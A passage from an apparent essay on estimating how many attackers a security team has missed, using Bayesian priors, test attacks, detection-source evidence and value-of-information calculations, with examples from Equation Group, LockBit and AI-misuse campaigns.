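Finding nobody hardly changes the estimated number of missed attackers. It makes attackers less likely, but it also makes it more likely that the team is bad at finding them, and the two effects almost cancel out. Several commenters on *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* point out that Warren's argument is partly right for this reason. If a group of saboteurs did exist, the lack of sabotage would suggest that it was disciplined, but the lack of sabotage was still evidence that no such group existed.

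Statisticians usually let d take any value between 0 and 1. Brennan and colleagues describe a standard model that combines a gamma prior on the rate with a beta prior on the reporting probability. If the team knows nothing about either quantity, its estimate depends on the largest number of attackers it is willing to consider. This is because, when every value of d is equally likely, the chance of finding exactly one of N attackers is 1 / (N + 1), which declines slowly as N grows. The table assumes that the team found one attacker and initially thought every number up to the maximum equally likely.

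| Largest number considered | Median estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 11 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 153 |
| 10,000 | 123 | 1,137 |

Without a maximum, the probabilities add up to infinity and there is no answer. Some ecologists avoid this by making the prior for N proportional to 1 / N, so that ten animals start out ten times as likely as a hundred. After one catch, this gives a 50% chance that the team found the only attacker, a 5% chance that there were 20 or more, and a 1% chance that there were 100 or more. These numbers result from the choice of prior. Gopalaswamy and Delampady (2016) make the same point about animals in *Examining posterior propriety in the Bayesian analysis of capture-recapture models*. If nobody has caught the same animal twice, information about the capture probability has to come from another source, and switching to the 1 / N prior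 doesn't supply it.

Test attacks are one such source. Suppose the team had launched 20 of them and noticed two. With a flat prior on N and no maximum, finding one real attacker would then give a median of about 20 and an average of 39, with a 5% chance of 125 or more. These figures are still high because a flat prior gives 1,000 attackers as much weight as one, but they can now be calculated without setting an arbitrary maximum.

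A team that wants a single number should also consider which errors would do the most harm. According to Schneider and colleagues, the statistician Adrian Raftery proposed in 1988 choosing the estimate that minimises the squared relative error (the error divided by the true number). With the 1 / N prior and one attacker found, his rule gives an estimate of 1.2 attackers. It is a poor rule for security because it penalises guessing three attackers when there is one about four times as heavily as guessing one when there are 100.

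### How the team found the attacker

The calculations so far use only the number of catches. How each one came about can matter more. Suppose that outsiders report 5% of the attackers a team misses, and that the team's own alerts catch either 10% or 80% of attackers, with each equally likely beforehand. (All three figures are invented.)

| How the team found its one attacker | Chance that its alerts catch 80% | Average number missed this year |
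|---|---|---|
| Its own routine alert | 66% | 1.1 |
| A tip from an outsider | 5% | 2.5 |

The count is one in both rows, but an outsider's tip more than doubles the estimated number of missed attackers. A team whose alerts catch 80% of attackers would rarely leave one for an outsider to find. A ransom note raises the estimate for a similar reason, since the team learned of the break-in only when the attacker announced it.

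Over several years, a team can compare how many attackers it finds itself with how many it learns about from tips. In this example, a strong team would find 80 attackers for every tip, and a weak one about two. In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. That is about 1.5 times as often as outsiders told them, which suggests weak detection, although companies that catch an intruder early have less reason to hire Mandiant. The cases that outsiders reported had lasted a median of 25 days, against nine for those the victims found, according to longform.social.

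If a team caught an attacker only because he left a server open to the public, its estimate of d should depend mainly on how often capable attackers make that mistake, not on how easy he was to catch afterwards. If one in 20 capable attackers makes it, and the team catches all of those and 1% of the rest, then d is about 6%, and each catch represents about 17 capable attackers, including the one caught.

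In hindsight, every attacker who was caught made a mistake. A useful test is whether the attacker could have achieved the same aim without the action that exposed them. GTG-1002 could not have attacked thirty organisations in a few weeks without sending many requests, so Anthropic can expect to catch similar campaigns. The user who exposed the Takaichi campaign did not need ChatGPT to edit his reports, so OpenAI can't assume the next such organisation will make the same mistake.

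### Attackers who learn and attackers who give up

Publishing a catch can change both λ and d. In February 2015 the security firm Kaspersky Lab exposed the Equation Group, hackers who had spied on computers in at least 42 countries for at least 14 years. SecurityWeek reports that documents WikiLeaks later published appear to confirm that the group belonged to the US National Security Agency. Two days after the exposure, CIA hackers began an online discussion titled "What did Equation do wrong, and how can we avoid doing the same?", according to Packet Storm's *CIA Analyzed Where The NSA Equation Group Went Wrong*.

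TechCentral.ie's *NSA and CIA may be behind Equation cyber group* explains that they concentrated on the mistakes that had let Kaspersky connect the group's tools with one another. A group that fixes those mistakes may be no harder to detect, but investigators who find its tools in three places may count three attackers instead of one. Learning from such mistakes can therefore raise the count of attackers as well as lower it.

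Suppose a company faces 20 capable attackers a year and finds four of them, then publishes its methods and finds only two the next year. That result could reflect fewer attackers or a lower d. If the publicity scared off half the attackers and d stayed at 20%, the company now misses eight. If it scared off nobody and the attackers all learned enough to halve d, the company misses 18, two more than before.

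Ransomware shows how hard it is to tell whether attackers have been deterred, have moved elsewhere, or are avoiding detection. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives figures on LockBit, a criminal network that supplied ransomware to about 190 affiliates, the groups and individuals who carried out attacks. After police took LockBit down, only 75 affiliates were using its portal in early 2025. Some may have been deterred, but the number of ransomware groups listing victims had meanwhile risen from 43 to 68, so some former affiliates had probably just moved. The average time that ransomware attackers spent inside a network also fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than a day in 2023. The security firm Secureworks thought this was probably because they wanted to avoid detection.

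If d changes over time, the team can add a separate d · T for each period. Suppose a team finds one attacker in its first year and none in its second. If d stays at 0.8, its estimate should fall from 1.54 to 0.95, but if attackers learned enough between the two years to reduce d to 0.2, the estimate should fall only to 1.33. After publishing a catch, the team should repeat its test attacks with testers who have read the publication. To allow for changes in λ, the team can shrink a and b by the same factor before each new year. Halving both keeps the mean the same but doubles the variance, so old evidence gradually counts for less.

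### Where the prior comes from

The obvious sources for a team's prior are its own data from earlier years and the minimum estimates it can get from repeat bans or from comparing lists with other companies. The team must not use the same catches both to set the prior and to update it.

Outside estimates are scarce. Murray and colleagues, whose December 2025 report comes from the risk research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, including the number of attackers behind each. For one kind, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by groups of about ten people, they estimated ten groups worldwide, with a 5th percentile of one and a 95th of 40. They started from about 700 ransomware affiliates and multiplied by a series of shares:

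700 × 1/3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 10

The shares are for groups that are the right size, that attack smaller companies, that both steal and encrypt data, and that get in through a software flaw. A Gamma distribution with a = 1.15 and b = 0.082 has about the same 5th and 95th percentiles as this range and a mean of 14, so a team could use it directly in the update.

There is reason to hesitate before using this figure as a prior. It covers a narrow type of attack on smaller companies worldwide, and it came from public reports that one expert reviewed. Murray and colleagues point out that victims can publish information only about attacks they have detected. A prior based on such reports therefore leaves out the attacks that victims missed, and updating it with a correct d won't add them back.

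Murray and colleagues asked experts a different question, which was how much AI would change the baseline figures. Nine of the 43 experts they invited took part, and only for the ransomware scenario. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Language models playing experts supplied the estimates for the other scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the only one with both kinds of estimate, the models' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The models also disagreed less with one another than the people did. A team that used them to set a prior for λ could therefore make it too low and too narrow. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites another study in which models' ratings had a positive bias, so a standard correction may not work. Murray and colleagues advise against using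 their exact numbers for decisions.

The prior for d matters at least as much. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) simulated what happens when an analyst's prior overestimates the reporting probability. The model's uncertainty estimates were still reasonably reliable, provided the prior was informative but not too strong. A security team should therefore use a somewhat wider range for d than its test results suggest.

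### Recording a forecast

After a search, people can easily find reasons why the result was what everyone expected. Warren could have cited either sabotage or its absence as proof of a conspiracy. A team can guard against this by writing down its expectations before the search.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the SaferAI report, uses a procedure called IDEA that is meant to reduce overconfidence. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. A security team could agree on who counts as a capable attacker and when the period ends, then use this procedure to estimate λ and d separately.

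Nobody can check a forecast of λ directly, so the team should also forecast things it will see, such as its number of catches. If d is 0.1, a team that found one attacker in the first year should expect a 73% chance of finding none in the second year, 21% for one, and 6% for two or more. If d is 0.8, the chances are 38%, 29% and 32%. Finding none would then favour weak detection by about two to one, and finding two or more would favour strong detection by about six to one. The team could also forecast how many catches will come from tips and how many old attacks it will find when it next searches stored logs.

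### When to measure and when to act

Sometimes uncertainty about d makes no difference to what a company should do. Suppose a company is considering keeping its most valuable model on isolated computers because it could never undo a theft. After the team in the example finds one attacker, the chance that it missed at least one more is 84% if d is 0.1 and 25% if d is 0.8. If a 25% chance is enough to justify the isolation, the company should isolate the model without waiting for a better estimate.

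Other choices do depend on d. Suppose each missed attacker causes $10 million of damage on average, and a new detector would prevent half of that damage. After one catch, the detector would save about $1.5 million if d is 0.8 and $15 million if d is 0.1.

| Cost of the detector | Best choice if d is 0.8 | Best choice if d is 0.1 | Value of knowing d |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Buy | Buy | Nothing |
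| $5 million | Don't buy | Buy | $2.2 million |
| $20 million | Don't buy | Don't buy | Nothing |

If the detector cost $5 million, buying it immediately would give the company an average net gain of $1.5 million, given the 63% chance that d is already 0.8. If the company measured d first and bought the detector only if d was 0.1, the average gain would rise to $3.7 million, before subtracting the cost of measuring. Measuring first would therefore be better than buying immediately, as long as it cost less than $2.2 million and didn't take so long that the attackers did their damage in the meantime.

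Ten different test attacks are enough to tell a detection probability of 0.1 from one of 0.8. If the company concludes that detection is strong when its team notices at least five of the ten, it will be wrong less than 1% of the time. Telling 0.1 from 0.05 would take hundreds of tests, and the answer would be less likely to change what the company buys.

Buying the detector first makes more sense if it is cheap, or if the company's testers can't imitate the attackers it fears most. A detector that works on stored logs can also help measure how weak the old detection was.
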